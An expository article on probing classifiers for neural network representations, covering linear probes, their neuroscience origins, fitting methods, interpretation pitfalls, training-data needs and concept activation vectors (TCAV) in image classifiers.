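# Probes: Training Classifiers on Neural Network Representations to Predict Concepts and Syntax

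## What a probe is

A probe is a small supervised model that researchers train on a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output, to find out what information they contain. The network has normally finished its own training, and its weights stay fixed while the probe trains. The probe receives only the activations and learns to predict a label that a person has chosen, such as whether a photograph contains stripes or whether a word is a noun.

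*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes probes as among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks compute internally. Training a probe takes little compute, but determining what a good score shows is much harder. This problem arose in neuroscience, where the method started, and remains in machine learning.

### Layers and representations

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero), and outputs a new list for the next layer. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the final output is close to the right answer, but nobody specifies what the lists in the middle should contain.

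These lists can be long. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) studies ResNet-50, an image classifier whose input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. Its last block of layers represents the picture as a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each, about 100,000 in all. The network uses these numbers to compute a score for each object category.

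A language model first breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token gets its own list of numbers, and each layer of the model revises that list based on other tokens. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the numbers for "bat" might at first represent features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

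A vector is an ordered list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension for each number. At each layer, a neural network computes a vector for its input or for each word of the input. This vector is the *representation* of the input or word at that layer, also called an "activation vector" or "embedding".

A reader can learn almost nothing from the raw numbers in a representation. The vector for "dog" in the middle of a language model consists of hundreds or thousands of decimals, none of them labeled "noun" or "animal". Examining one entry at a time doesn't help much, because single units often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Barez and colleagues call this polysemanticity. One hypothesis is that networks encode more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. However, units can be polysemantic even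 when there are enough of them for each concept to have its own.

There is also a geometric reason. Suppose the next layer uses a representation *v* only by multiplying it by a weight matrix *W*. Rotate the whole space by some rotation *R*, so that the earlier layers produce *Rv* instead of *v*, and replace *W* with *WR*⁻¹. The next layer then computes *WR*⁻¹*Rv*, which equals *Wv*, so the network behaves as before even though almost every coordinate has changed. Where a network allows this, its axes are no different from other directions, and a concept can lie along any direction.

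Inside some layers, the network applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately. This singles out the coordinate axes, and one coordinate there can sometimes stand for one concept. But in general, a researcher who wants to find nouns has to look for a combination of coordinates, without knowing in advance which one. A probe is a way to find such a combination from labelled examples.

### Stripes and sentence structure

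An image classifier trained to name objects such as zebras, sofas and fire engines might compute something about stripes when it identifies a zebra, even if its training labels never mention stripes. To test whether it does, a researcher collects a concept set of photographs that contain stripes and a second set of photographs that do not. She runs both sets through the network, records the representation of each photograph at one layer, and trains a probe to tell the sets apart. If the probe is linear, the direction perpendicular to its decision boundary is the concept activation vector for stripes.

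The other case concerns grammar. A language model learns from raw text, which lacks the labels linguists add to mark nouns and subjects. A part-of-speech tag gives a word's grammatical category in its sentence, so "walk" is a noun in "a long walk" and a verb in "they walk". A dependency tree shows a sentence's structure by linking every word except one to the word it depends on.

In the syntax tree of "The dog that chased the cats barks", the main verb, "barks", is at the top. "Dog" is attached to "barks" as its subject, "chased" is attached to "dog" because the clause about chasing describes the dog, and "cats" is attached to "chased". "Cats" is right next to "barks" in the sentence but three links away from it in the tree, while "dog" is only one link away. Choosing between "bark" and "barks" based on the nearest noun would therefore give the wrong answer. A language model that reliably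 gets such sentences right presumably has some information about which noun is the subject, and a researcher can look for it by training a probe on the vectors of the individual words.

*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys both probing and concept activation vectors. It uses "probing" for classifiers that choose among several labels, often linguistic ones, and treats concept activation vectors, which use one yes-or-no classifier per concept, as a related method. The distinction seems to be mostly a matter of habit. In both methods, a supervised model predicts a human label from the representations of a fixed network, which is all the usual definition of a probe requires.

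### The definition

Write *h* for the part of the network that runs from the input up to the chosen layer, so that *h(x)* is the representation of the input *x*. Let *y* be the label of that input. A probe is a function *g* that takes *h(x)* and returns a guess at *y*. To fit it, the researcher collects *n* labelled inputs, computes *h(x)* for each, and picks from some family *G* of functions the one with the smallest average error:

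ĝ = argmin over *g* in *G* of (1/*n*) Σᵢ L(*g*(*h*(*x*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ)

L is a loss, a number that grows as the guess gets worse. Training minimises L by adjusting only *g*. The network *h* is frozen, so the probe's errors never change the network's weights.

*G* is most commonly the family of linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the representation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts "stripes" if the total is above zero. With the representation (2, −1, 0.5), the weights (1, 2, −4) and the constant 1, the total is 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1, so the classifier predicts "no stripes". The points where the total is zero form a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and all points on the same side of it get the same label. When there are more than two labels, as with parts of speech, the probe computes one total per label and predicts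 the label with the largest total.

A probe can score well on its training examples by fitting quirks specific to them. The researcher therefore splits the labelled data into a training set for fitting the probe and a test set for scoring it. Suppose she has 1,000 photographs, half of them with stripes, and uses 800 for training and a balanced 200 for testing. If the probe classifies 180 of those 200 correctly, its accuracy is 90 per cent, whereas random guessing would average 50 per cent. She can also rotate the test set. In the standard routine, described in *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017), each portion of the data serves as the test set once, and the researcher averages the scores.

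Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives much the same definition and points out that a probe's result depends on the network, the network's training data, and the experimenter's choices. The choice of layer matters because a label that is hard to predict at one layer may be easy to predict at another. The choice of inputs matters too. If all the photographs of stripes show shirts, the probe may learn to detect shirts instead of stripes.

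The researcher also chooses the label. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, specify in their definition that the features to be predicted come from outside the system under study. Linguists devised parts of speech to describe languages, and a network may not divide up words in the same way. Finally, the researcher chooses *G*, the family of classifiers. A linear family can draw only flat boundaries, while a sufficiently rich one can detect almost any pattern, including patterns that the network's own later layers could not use.

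Researchers also choose a direction of prediction, usually without saying so. They can predict the label from the representation, which neuroscientists call a decoding model, or the representation from the label, which they call an encoding model. An encoding model measures how much of the variation in the representation the label explains. Ivanova and colleagues recommend encoding models for some purposes, such as deciding which of two sets of features fits a network better, but they found that the vast majority of probes on artificial networks were decoders.

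### Where the method came from

Functional magnetic resonance imaging tracks changes in blood oxygenation in small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Traditional analyses treated voxels one at a time or averaged them over a whole region. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, looked at the pattern across many voxels. They showed six people nonsense images and pictures of faces, cats and five kinds of man-made object, and split each person's scans in half. Then they checked whether, for example, the chair pattern in one half correlated better with the chair pattern in the other half than with the shoe pattern in that other half.

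Haxby and colleagues identified the right category in 96 per cent of pairwise comparisons by comparing correlations, without training a classifier. When they removed the voxels that responded most strongly to either of the two categories, the figure fell only to 94 per cent. Information about the category was spread across the whole pattern, including the weak responses, much as a concept in a network can be spread across many coordinates. Two years later Cox and Savoy (2003), in *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) "brain reading"*, applied trained classifiers, including support vector machines, to patterns of activity in the visual cortex.

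Belinkov traces the idea in language research to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. Until then, researchers had mostly judged such embeddings by how well a larger system performed with them, and the classifiers offered a finer test. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight trained classifiers on the hidden states of a translation network to find out how much syntax it had learned without any being built in. Other groups began studying vectors for whole sentences at around the same time.

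Alain and Bengio applied the method to image classifiers in the same year and called their linear classifiers "probes". They compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. The comparison fits in that a probe does not disturb the network it measures. But a probe does not come calibrated as a thermometer does, because it has to learn its parameters from the same labels that the researcher wants to detect. Alain and Bengio openly proposed allowing measuring instruments with trainable parts.

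### From prediction to representation

Most of the interest in probes comes from inferring that a network represents a concept because a probe can predict the concept's label from the network's representations. Saying that a network represents a concept is a stronger claim than saying it has representations, since any vector at a layer is a representation in the technical sense, whatever it contains. Ritchie and colleagues offer a fairly modest standard for the stronger claim, under which an internal state represents something if it carries information about it and plays a role in the system on the basis of that information. A probe's score is evidence about whether the state carries the information, but not direct evidence about whether the system uses it.

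Ritchie and colleagues call the neuroscientific version of this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false, because researchers rarely know what information a classifier uses. For example, most cells in a visual area called MT+ encode the direction of motion, whereas fewer than half of the neurons in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all. Yet classifiers decode motion more robustly from scans of the primary visual cortex, so ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would wrongly suggest that this area plays the larger role in perceiving motion.

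Some of these problems are specific to brains. In an artificial network, a researcher can read every coordinate exactly, whereas a voxel combines the activity of many cells. She can also change a coordinate and see how the output changes. But what a probe can predict may still differ from what the network represents, and this can happen in four ways.

The probe may have learned the task by itself. With enough parameters, it can memorise that "dog" is a noun. Ivanova and colleagues cite a result by Hewitt and Liang in which an overly flexible probe memorised randomly assigned labels.

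A representation may contain information encoded in such a complex way that only an elaborate probe can extract it. Neuroscientists speak of "decoding from the retina". A classifier may be able to recognise objects from the retina's activity, but that doesn't mean the retina recognises objects.

The network may also not use the information a probe finds. For example, a layer could contain information about stripes left over from earlier processing, while the score for "zebra" depends on the animal's shape.

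The probe may also be tracking something else that tends to accompany the label. Barez and colleagues mention that word frequency correlates with part of speech. Similarly, if every photograph of stripes in the concept set shows a zebra on a savannah, a probe trained to detect stripes may detect grass instead.

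## Fitting a linear probe

Researchers fit linear probes in much the same way whether the label is "striped", "noun" or something more abstract. They reduce one layer's output to a single vector per example, then choose a method for finding the weights.

### From labelled inputs to vectors

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used linear probes to study whether language models distinguish six kinds of moral concern, including care, fairness and loyalty. The dataset has 40 pairs of sentences for each kind. One sentence in each pair involves the concern, and the other is neutral but similar in length, structure and topic, so that a probe cannot simply rely on those features to tell them apart. Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on 32 pairs and tested it on the other 8.

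The main network in that study was OLMo-2 1B, a small language model with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per token at each layer. Running a sentence through the network once produces the representations at every layer, so a researcher can probe all 16 from a single pass. Because the network is frozen, she can also save the representations and reuse them each time the probe goes through the training set. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 pictures per second through ResNet-50 but could read about 6,000 saved representations per second from a hard disk.

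A linear probe needs the same number of coordinates for every example, but sentences differ in length. If the label belongs to a word, such as its part of speech, the researcher can use that word's vector. If the tokenizer has split the word, she has to pick one piece's vector or average them. If the label belongs to a whole sentence, she can average the vectors of all its tokens, as Reblitz-Richardson did, though averaging can dilute a property that shows up at only one or two words of a long text. She can also use the vector of a single token that comes late enough to reflect the rest. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used the full stop's vector because earlier work had found that it captures the content of the preceding sentence.

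The last block of the image network ResNet-50 outputs about 100,000 numbers per picture, so a linear probe for 1,000 object categories would need about 100 million weights. To shrink the probe, Alain and Bengio averaged each of the block's 2,048 channels over the 7 by 7 grid of positions, which left 2,048 numbers. These averages can still reflect how much of the picture is striped, but not where the stripes are.

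They instead picked 1,000 coordinates at random from each layer of Inception v3, another image classifier, and used the same ones for every picture. Some early layers output a few million numbers, and a probe that used all of them would take up more storage than the network itself. They acknowledged that the random subset was not quite fair, since it kept a quarter of a layer with 4,000 numbers but only about 0.2% of one with 426,320. Using fewer coordinates also makes it harder for the probe to fit noise in the training set, including randomly assigned labels.

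### The softmax probe

Suppose the vector *h* has *d* coordinates and there are *D* possible labels. The probe has a weight matrix *W* with one row of *d* weights per label, and a vector *b* with one constant per label. *Wh* + *b* is then a list of *D* totals, *z*₁ to *z*_D. The softmax function turns these totals into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), where *z* = *Wh* + *b*

The exponentials are all positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if the totals for noun, verb and adjective are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

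The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log *p*_y, where *p*_y is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label *y*. In the example, the loss is about 0.41 if the word is a noun and 2.41 if it is an adjective. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimize the average loss over the training examples.

This problem is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph of the loss never passes below the graph. To see why, substitute the softmax formula into the loss:

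L = log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ) − *z*_y

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a convex function of the totals. Because *h* is fixed, the totals are linear in *W* and *b*, and a convex function of linear functions is convex, so the logarithm is also convex in *W* and *b*. The loss stays convex after subtracting *z*_y, which is also linear, and averaging over examples. A convex function has no local minimum worse than the global one, so the optimiser cannot get stuck at a poor solution. If the network's weights could also change, *h* would no longer be fixed and the argument would fail. Alain and Bengio noted that probes with several layers lose this advantage too.

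But there may be no best *finite* set of weights. If a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, doubling every weight and constant makes each correct prediction more confident and lowers the loss, however many times it is repeated. Such a boundary usually exists when there are fewer examples than coordinates. Each of Reblitz-Richardson's probes, for example, had 2,049 parameters and was trained on only 64 sentences. Many boundaries can then separate the training set perfectly, and the data alone are not enough to determine which is best for new examples.

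Regularisation addresses this by adding a penalty for large weights, typically λ times the sum of their squares. With the penalty there is exactly one best *W*. A larger λ keeps the weights smaller, which makes the probe less sensitive to quirks of individual examples but can make it miss real patterns. The researcher sets aside a validation set, fits the probe with several values of λ, and keeps the value that gives the lowest validation error. The researcher can also stop training when the validation error stops falling, as Alain and Bengio did on handwritten digits.

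She should use the test set only after making these choices. If she picks λ, or the layer, by looking at test scores, the best score will be partly luck. Reblitz-Richardson reports perfect peak accuracy for all six moral concerns, but each peak is the best score from 16 layers, measured on at most 16 test sentences. As Reblitz-Richardson points out, 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 per cent.

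### Logistic regression, class means and linear discriminant analysis

With two labels, the softmax probe reduces to logistic regression, which has one weight vector *w* and one constant *b*. The probability of "stripes" is 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))), where *w*·*h* is the weighted sum of the coordinates of *h*.

A simpler method, the difference of class means, needs no optimisation. The researcher averages the representations of the striped photographs to get **μ**₊, averages the others to get **μ**₋, and uses **μ**₊ − **μ**₋ as the weight vector.

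Linear discriminant analysis corrects that difference for the variation within each class:

*w* = Σ⁻¹(**μ**₊ − **μ**₋)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies within a class and how each pair of coordinates varies together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions in which examples of the same class differ a lot. If both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance, no classifier does better on average than linear discriminant analysis. Given enough data, logistic regression approaches the same boundary in that case, and it does not depend on these assumptions. Linear discriminant analysis must also estimate Σ, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries for 2,048 coordinates, so it needs its own regularisation when the dataset is small.

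The difference of means and the other two methods can give quite different vectors, as an example with two coordinates shows. Let *s* be the concept, equal to +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent, with both equally likely. Let *n* be random noise from a standard normal distribution, independent of *s*. The representation is

*h*₁ = *s* + *n*, *h*₂ = *n*

The second coordinate alone contains no information about the concept. But *h*₁ − *h*₂ = *s*, so the weights (1, −1) recover the concept exactly. If the concept is present and *n* = −1.5, for example, the representation is (−0.5, −1.5). The first coordinate is negative, which wrongly suggests that the concept is absent, but subtracting the second coordinate gives +1.

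The mean is (1, 0) for examples with the concept and (−1, 0) for those without it, because the noise averages out. The difference of means is (2, 0), so a probe along this direction classifies by the sign of *h*₁ and does not use the second coordinate. It misclassifies an example when the noise is larger than 1 in the wrong direction, which gives an accuracy of about 84 per cent.

With enough data, logistic regression finds weights close to (1, −1), because the two classes lie on the parallel lines *h*₁ − *h*₂ = 1 and *h*₁ − *h*₂ = −1, and only a boundary between those lines separates them. Linear discriminant analysis cannot invert Σ here because both coordinates contain exactly the same noise. If each coordinate also has a little independent noise with variance ε, its formula gives weights proportional to (1 + ε, −1), which approach (1, −1) as ε shrinks.

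### Reading a concept out versus moving the representation

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance. The best classifier gives both channels equally large weights, so a researcher who took a large weight as a sign of the brain signal would mistakenly look for it in the second channel.

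In a second example, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel's mean differs between classes, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. Linear discriminant analysis gives weights proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative channel even gets the larger weight. The weighted sum has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

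A weight vector has to do two jobs, namely pick up the concept and cancel whatever else varies. Haufe and colleagues call it a filter. They call the direction in which the concept changes the measurements a pattern, and show how to get from one to the other. For a single weight vector *w*, the pattern is

*a* = Σₕ*w* / var(*w*·*h*)

where Σₕ is the covariance of the representations over all examples, from both classes together. In the two-coordinate example, *h*₁ has variance 2, *h*₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying this matrix by (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Since *w*·*h* = *s* has variance 1, the pattern is (1, 0), which is correct because raising *s* by 1 raises *h*₁ by 1 and leaves *h*₂ alone.

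So the weight vector describes how to read a concept out of a representation, and its direction may differ from that of the change the concept produces in the representation. The difference of class means is usually a better estimate of that change, although it also includes anything else that differs between the two sets of examples. In neuroscience, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the conversion because raw weights can be large at brain locations that carry no relevant signal but help cancel correlated noise.

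Image networks have the same problem. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) produced versions of the same picture with and without a concept, for example by adding a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions. They computed how the concept changed the representation and compared that change with two estimates, the weights of a support vector machine (another linear classifier) and the difference of class means. Across all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, and on three datasets, the difference of means was closer in direction to the true change, although the classifier's weights separated the examples better.

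Pahde and colleagues also show that scaling alone can change the weight vector's direction. If one coordinate's values are multiplied by 1,000, the probe needs a weight 1,000 times smaller to get the same effect from it, while the difference of means along that coordinate becomes 1,000 times larger. Putting all coordinates on a similar scale before fitting made the direction of the classifier's weight vector more accurate, but in their experience researchers often skip this step.

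The choice of method can also change a study's numbers. Reblitz-Richardson measured how similar the six moral directions were using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.22 with probe weights and 0.41 with differences of means. Both figures are valid, but similarities between probe weights in one study shouldn't be compared with similarities between mean differences in another.

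### Alain and Bengio's experiments

Alain and Bengio mostly trained their probes to predict the same labels that the network had learned to predict. They wanted to see how the classes become easier to separate from layer to layer.

On ResNet-50, with 1,000 ImageNet object categories, a probe after the first block of layers misclassified 94 per cent of validation pictures. The error fell almost steadily from block to block and reached 31 per cent at the last one. Vector size may explain some of the fall, since the averaged representation has 256 numbers in the early blocks and 2,048 in the last three. It can't explain all of it, because the error fell from 77 to 51 per cent across six consecutive blocks with 1,024 numbers each. Averaging over positions probably also makes the early layers look worse than they are, because an edge detector's average response carries little information about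 an object's shape.

The training objective directly requires only the last layer to separate the classes with flat boundaries, so Alain and Bengio were surprised that the intermediate layers improved so regularly. They saw a similar layer-by-layer improvement in Inception v3. Later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than earlier ones, so the improvement must come from arranging the same information in a way that is easier for a linear probe to use.

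They also probed a small, untrained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its weights were random, yet the probe's error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent across its layers. Most of the drop came from the first function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Random weighted sums followed by such a function produce many new features of the picture, and some happen to help separate the digits. A low probe error is therefore not enough to show that training gave the network its useful features.

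Alain and Bengio used probes to find a fault in a network they had deliberately made too deep. The network, built for MNIST, had 128 layers of 128 units each and would normally fail to train. Adding a skip connection, a path that carries the input past the first 64 layers, made it trainable. But probes in those 64 layers showed that no useful signal was passing through them, even though their weights were not zero. The network had learned to do without half of its layers, which someone watching only the final loss might have missed.

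### Why a linear probe is often enough

Although neural networks are highly non-linear, weighted sums of their internal coordinates can reveal a lot, partly because the networks use such sums themselves. The output layer of an ordinary classifier is a linear map followed by a softmax, just like the probe, so the earlier layers have to produce vectors that a linear map can use. The middle layers also start by computing weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs.

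In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) develop this idea for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, and each layer adds its output to that vector. A weight matrix turns the final vector into scores for the next token. The attention mechanism, which copies information between tokens, also does so through weight matrices. Saurez and colleagues prove that if a feature can be read through such a linear map, its information must lie in a part of the space that stays the same across contexts. For example, "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" would share a direction.

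The theorem's definition of a feature already requires that a linear map can recover the feature's value in every context. The theorem therefore describes what follows from linear readability, but doesn't establish that any given concept is linearly readable. According to the paper, it also may not cover features that act through non-linear parts of the network, such as the mechanism that determines which tokens attend to which.

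Their experiment is more informative about the cause. They trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, but replaced its linear output layer with a small non-linear network. In one run this non-linear output layer reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached only about 20 per cent. In other runs the network arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear probe also succeeded. So a network can solve a task without making the answer linearly readable, if no later layer requires it. Jiang and colleagues had proposed a different explanation in 2024, that linear directions arise from next-token prediction and the tendencies of gradient descent. The two explanations are compatible. Some runs developed the circular pattern even though the output layer didn't require it, which suggests that training itself has some influence.

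Zhang and McCoy propose a more specific structure, based on roles and fillers. In "the actor will see the chef", the roles are subject, verb and object, and the fillers are "actor", "see" and "chef". Each role has a vector *r* and each filler a vector *f*. Multiplying every entry of *f* by every entry of *r* gives a table of numbers, written *f* ⊗ *r*, and the sentence's representation is the sum of these tables:

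*f*(actor) ⊗ *r*(subject) + *f*(see) ⊗ *r*(verb) + *f*(chef) ⊗ *r*(object)

In the simplest case, the role vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The sum then stores the three fillers side by side, and a probe for the subject only has to read the first block of numbers. In a real network, the blocks would be mixed together. But as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, each role has a vector *u* whose dot product is 1 with that role vector and 0 with the others. Multiplying the table by *u* leaves only the filler of the chosen role, and a linear probe can do this because the operation is linear.

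To test the idea, Zhang and McCoy fitted a role-filler model to the representations of several frozen networks and calculated probe weights from it, without training a probe on the labels. These probes largely matched trained ones, and both did worse at the same positions. The sentences in the study all followed one template, with 77 occupations and 5 verbs, and the researchers specified the roles by hand, so it is unclear how far the result extends to ordinary text. Linear probes also could not fully recover the digits at certain positions in some recurrent networks (an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time), even though these networks reproduced every sequence correctly.

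### How much training data a probe needs

Published probes have used from a few dozen examples to whole collections of images, and the right number seems to depend mainly on how varied the concept is. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. The probes had to detect whether a situation was high-stakes, a reply could harm a person, or a reply followed the user's instruction. The score was AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

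Checkervarty cut the training set from 590 conversations to 80 for probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT, a language model from Google. When the prompt for writing the conversations described the kinds the probes would be tested on, scores fell by at most 0.024 for the high-stakes probes and at most 0.055 for the harm probes. Scores for the instruction probes fell by between 0.08 and 0.21, depending on which model had written the conversations. Checkervarty also estimated how many examples a probe needs to reach half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 for the high-stakes and harm concepts and 164 for instruction-following.

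The results suggest that instruction-following is more difficult for probes because training on one kind of example carries over less well to other kinds, rather than because the concept itself is harder. An assistant can fail to follow an instruction by refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document the user supplied, or repeating its previous answer when the user has moved on. When Checkervarty trained and tested probes on one kind of example at a time, they needed only about 7 to 17 examples to make half of their improvement, whatever the concept. But within the generated data, a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation scored 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction-following.

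Checkervarty turns this into a rule of thumb. If a concept has *K* kinds and a probe trained on one kind averages an AUROC of *T* on the others, the mixed dataset needs about 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*) times as many examples as a single kind. This factor ranges from 1 with perfect transfer to *K* with chance-level transfer. For six kinds and *T* = 0.80, the formula gives 3, but the measured factor for generated instruction data was about 5, so the rule is only a rough guide. The study covers three concepts and mostly one linear probe design, and many of the fitted curves leave wide uncertainty about the half-way point.

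More training data of the wrong kind can lower a probe's score. When the model writing the conversations received only a general description of instruction-following, one set of probes scored 0.78 when trained on 80 conversations and 0.71 on 590.

These figures measure accuracy on the label, and a researcher who wants to interpret the weight vector as a direction may need more data. Reblitz-Richardson tested how stable the direction was by resampling the 32 training pairs with replacement 200 times, refitting the probe each time, and comparing the new weights with the original ones. In the first six layers, the average cosine similarity was only 0.74 to 0.80, although the probes there already classified most test sentences correctly. Reblitz-Richardson counts a direction as stable above 0.8, which still allows a typical angle of up to 37 degrees between the original direction and a refitted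 one.

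## Concept activation vectors and TCAV in image networks

Researchers can use a linear probe to check whether stripes are predictable from a layer of an image network. Usually they also want to know whether stripes affect the output, for instance by raising the network's score for "zebra". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method for this called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which calculates how the class score changes when a representation moves slightly along the concept activation vector (CAV).

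The common alternative at the time was the saliency map, an image that marks how strongly each pixel affects the class score. Each map covers one picture, so someone studying the effect of stripes has to look through many maps and judge by eye. TCAV gives one number for a whole class and works for any concept a user can illustrate with pictures.

### From example pictures to a score

The researcher starts with a set of pictures that show the concept and a set of counterexamples, usually random pictures. The concept pictures need not come from the network's training data, and the concept need not be one of the network's labels. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from an image search engine.

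She then trains a linear probe to separate the two sets at one layer. Kim and colleagues join all of a convolutional layer's activations into one long vector, whereas Alain and Bengio averaged them over positions. The probe's weight vector is perpendicular to its boundary. Dividing this vector by its length gives the CAV, a vector *v* of length 1 that points towards the concept set.

The next step uses pictures of the class, here zebras. Let *f(x)* be the representation of picture *x*, and let *h*ₖ be the rest of the network, which turns a representation into the score for class *k* before the softmax. The gradient ∇*h*ₖ(*f(x)*) lists how fast this score rises as each coordinate rises. Its dot product with the CAV is the picture's sensitivity to the concept:

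S(*x*) = ∇*h*ₖ(*f(x)*) · *v*

This is a directional derivative, the rate at which the class score changes as the representation starts to move along *v*. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which S is positive.

Suppose the layer has only two coordinates and the probe's weights are (3, 4). Their length is 5, so *v* = (0.6, 0.8). Five zebra pictures might then give these results:

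| Picture | Gradient of the zebra score | S |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra 1 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| Zebra 2 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| Zebra 3 | (3, −2) | 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2 |
| Zebra 4 | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Zebra 5 | (0, −5) | 0 − 4.0 = −4.0 |

For zebra 1, a step of 0.01 along *v* would raise the zebra score by about 0.02. S is positive for four of the five pictures, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Researchers read TCAV scores near 1 as a positive influence of the concept on the class, scores near 0 as a negative influence, and scores near 0.5 as neutral.

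### What the score leaves out

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, not its size. In the example, the TCAV score is 0.8, but the five sensitivities average −0.12, so moving all five representations slightly along *v* would lower the average zebra score. Similarly, if the TCAV score is 0.9 for stripes and 0.7 for black fur, stripes raise the zebra score in more pictures, but black fur could still have the larger effect. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could also take the size of S into account.

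The score also becomes all-or-nothing near the end of a network. Suppose only a linear layer lies between the representation *a* and the class scores. Then

*h*ₖ(*a*) = *w*ₖ · *a* + *b*ₖ

and the gradient is *w*ₖ for every picture. S is then *w*ₖ · *v* for every picture too, so the TCAV score must be 1 if this number is positive and 0 otherwise. This happens in ResNet-50, for example, where the steps after the last block are an average over positions and a linear layer, both of which are linear. A researcher who reports 0.7 for a CAV at that layer must have averaged over several CAVs. The 0.7 then means that 70 per cent of the CAVs had a positive *w*ₖ · *v*, and it has nothing to do with the share of zebras.

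Earlier in the network, non-linear steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero make the gradient depend on the picture. A single CAV can produce a score between 0 and 1 only in these earlier layers.

### The significance test and relative CAVs

A probe trained to separate two sets of random pictures also yields a CAV, and this meaningless CAV still produces a TCAV score. To filter out such cases, Kim and colleagues train each concept's probe many times, typically 500, each time against a different set of random pictures. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, with a Bonferroni correction that divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. With two hypotheses, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

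In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras, but the test removed it. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" always ranked as the most important texture for zebras.

A small effect can pass the test. If the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is about 0.009, and an average of 0.53 passes easily. The test also cannot detect a fault in the concept set, such as grass in every striped picture, because all 500 runs use the same set.

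Related concepts often have similar CAVs. Stripes, dots and meshes are all textures, and a probe that separates any of them from random photographs may mostly learn to tell textures from photographs. Kim and colleagues therefore also use relative CAVs, whose counterexamples show related concepts. A relative CAV for stripes comes from a probe that separates striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones.

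A relative CAV answers a comparative question, which is easiest to see if the researcher uses differences of means as CAVs and doesn't rescale them. Write **μ** for the average representation of a set. Then

**μ**(stripes) − **μ**(dots) = [**μ**(stripes) − **μ**(random)] − [**μ**(dots) − **μ**(random)]

Since S is a dot product with the CAV, the relative sensitivity is the sensitivity to stripes minus the sensitivity to dots. If these are −1 and −3, the relative sensitivity is +2. It is positive even though stripes lower the class score, because dots lower it more. Many of the scores in Kim and colleagues' experiments are relative in this way.

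### Experiments on image classifiers

Kim and colleagues first checked whether CAVs match the concepts they are named after. They sorted pictures by the cosine similarity between each picture's representation and a CAV. The top three striped pictures for a "CEO" CAV showed pinstripes, and the top three necktie pictures for a "model women" CAV showed women wearing neckties. These CAVs evidently captured something associated with the concept, such as business suits, which is weaker than capturing the concept itself.

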